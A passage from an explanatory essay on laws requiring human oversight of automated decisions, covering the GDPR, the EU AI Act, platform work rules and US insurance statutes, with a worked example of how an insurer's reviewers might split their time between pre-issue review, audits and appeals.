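| EU Digital Services Act | Published indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation | Reasons for each decision, and qualified staff to supervise complaints | No, though the first decision can be fully automated |
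| California's 2024 law on health insurance | Regular reviews of how the software performs | A decision by a qualified clinician before a denial on medical grounds | No |
| EU Platform Work Directive | An evaluation at least every two years | A human decision before a platform suspends or dismisses a worker | No |

Trading rules come closest to allowing population checks alone. The American rule, which the SEC first enforced against Knight Capital, requires brokers to apply limits before an order reaches the exchange. The EU regulation requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, and requires both the trader in charge and a separate risk team to monitor trading. A blocked order doesn't need a hearing because the firm can send it again and loses at most some money.

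The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Green objects mainly to the word "solely", since a company could escape the rule by adding someone who approves everything. European regulators have said that token human review doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023 by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

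The UK's 2025 reform permits most fully automated decisions if the required safeguards are in place, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. It also treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. It would be hard to argue that someone who signed off on a decision after 1.2 seconds met that standard.

The AI Act covers high-risk uses such as public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment. Article 14 requires a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it and to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and Article 72 requires its supplier to collect data on how it performs in use. These duties amount to a circuit breaker, but the Act sets no threshold for tripping it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect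 in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The draft only required users to follow the supplier's instructions. The final text partly addresses this by requiring users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

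California's insurance law is the most explicit in requiring a look at the individual case. Software that helps judge medical necessity may not rely solely on group data and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a regulator will need a population check, such as a record of review times, to tell whether the reviews are genuine.

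Laws on dismissal are less settled. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The EU directive applies to people who work through platforms, such as delivery riders, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

### Which decisions need both

The argument for individual consideration applies only to decisions against someone. A patient has no complaint when the insurer pays a claim by mistake, so random audits and billing charts are enough for the 18,000 daily payments. They are also enough for a blocked trade or a retried software request, as long as automatic checks catch any single action that could do great damage.

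A small denial that the insurer can reverse needs population checks, a stated reason and a person who will reconsider it on request. Having someone read every such denial before it is issued would cost more than it saves. If a mistake could make someone lose their health, job or main income, a person with enough time to consider the case should make the decision before it takes effect. Population checks are still necessary in these cases, because only they can show whether the reviewers are correcting anything.

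Each day, the insurer's ten reviewers could read the 20 urgent denials before they go out, audit 100 others at random and decide the usual 115 appeals, a total of 235 files at 20 minutes each. They would correct about 24 of the 100 wrong denials, most of them through appeals. If every error has a different cause, reading all 2,000 files hurriedly would do better by catching more than a quarter of the mistakes. But if the reviewers find the misread diagnosis code during the audit and someone fixes it, only about 30 wrong denials a day would remain uncorrected, and hurried reviewers would have to catch 70 of the 100 to match that.
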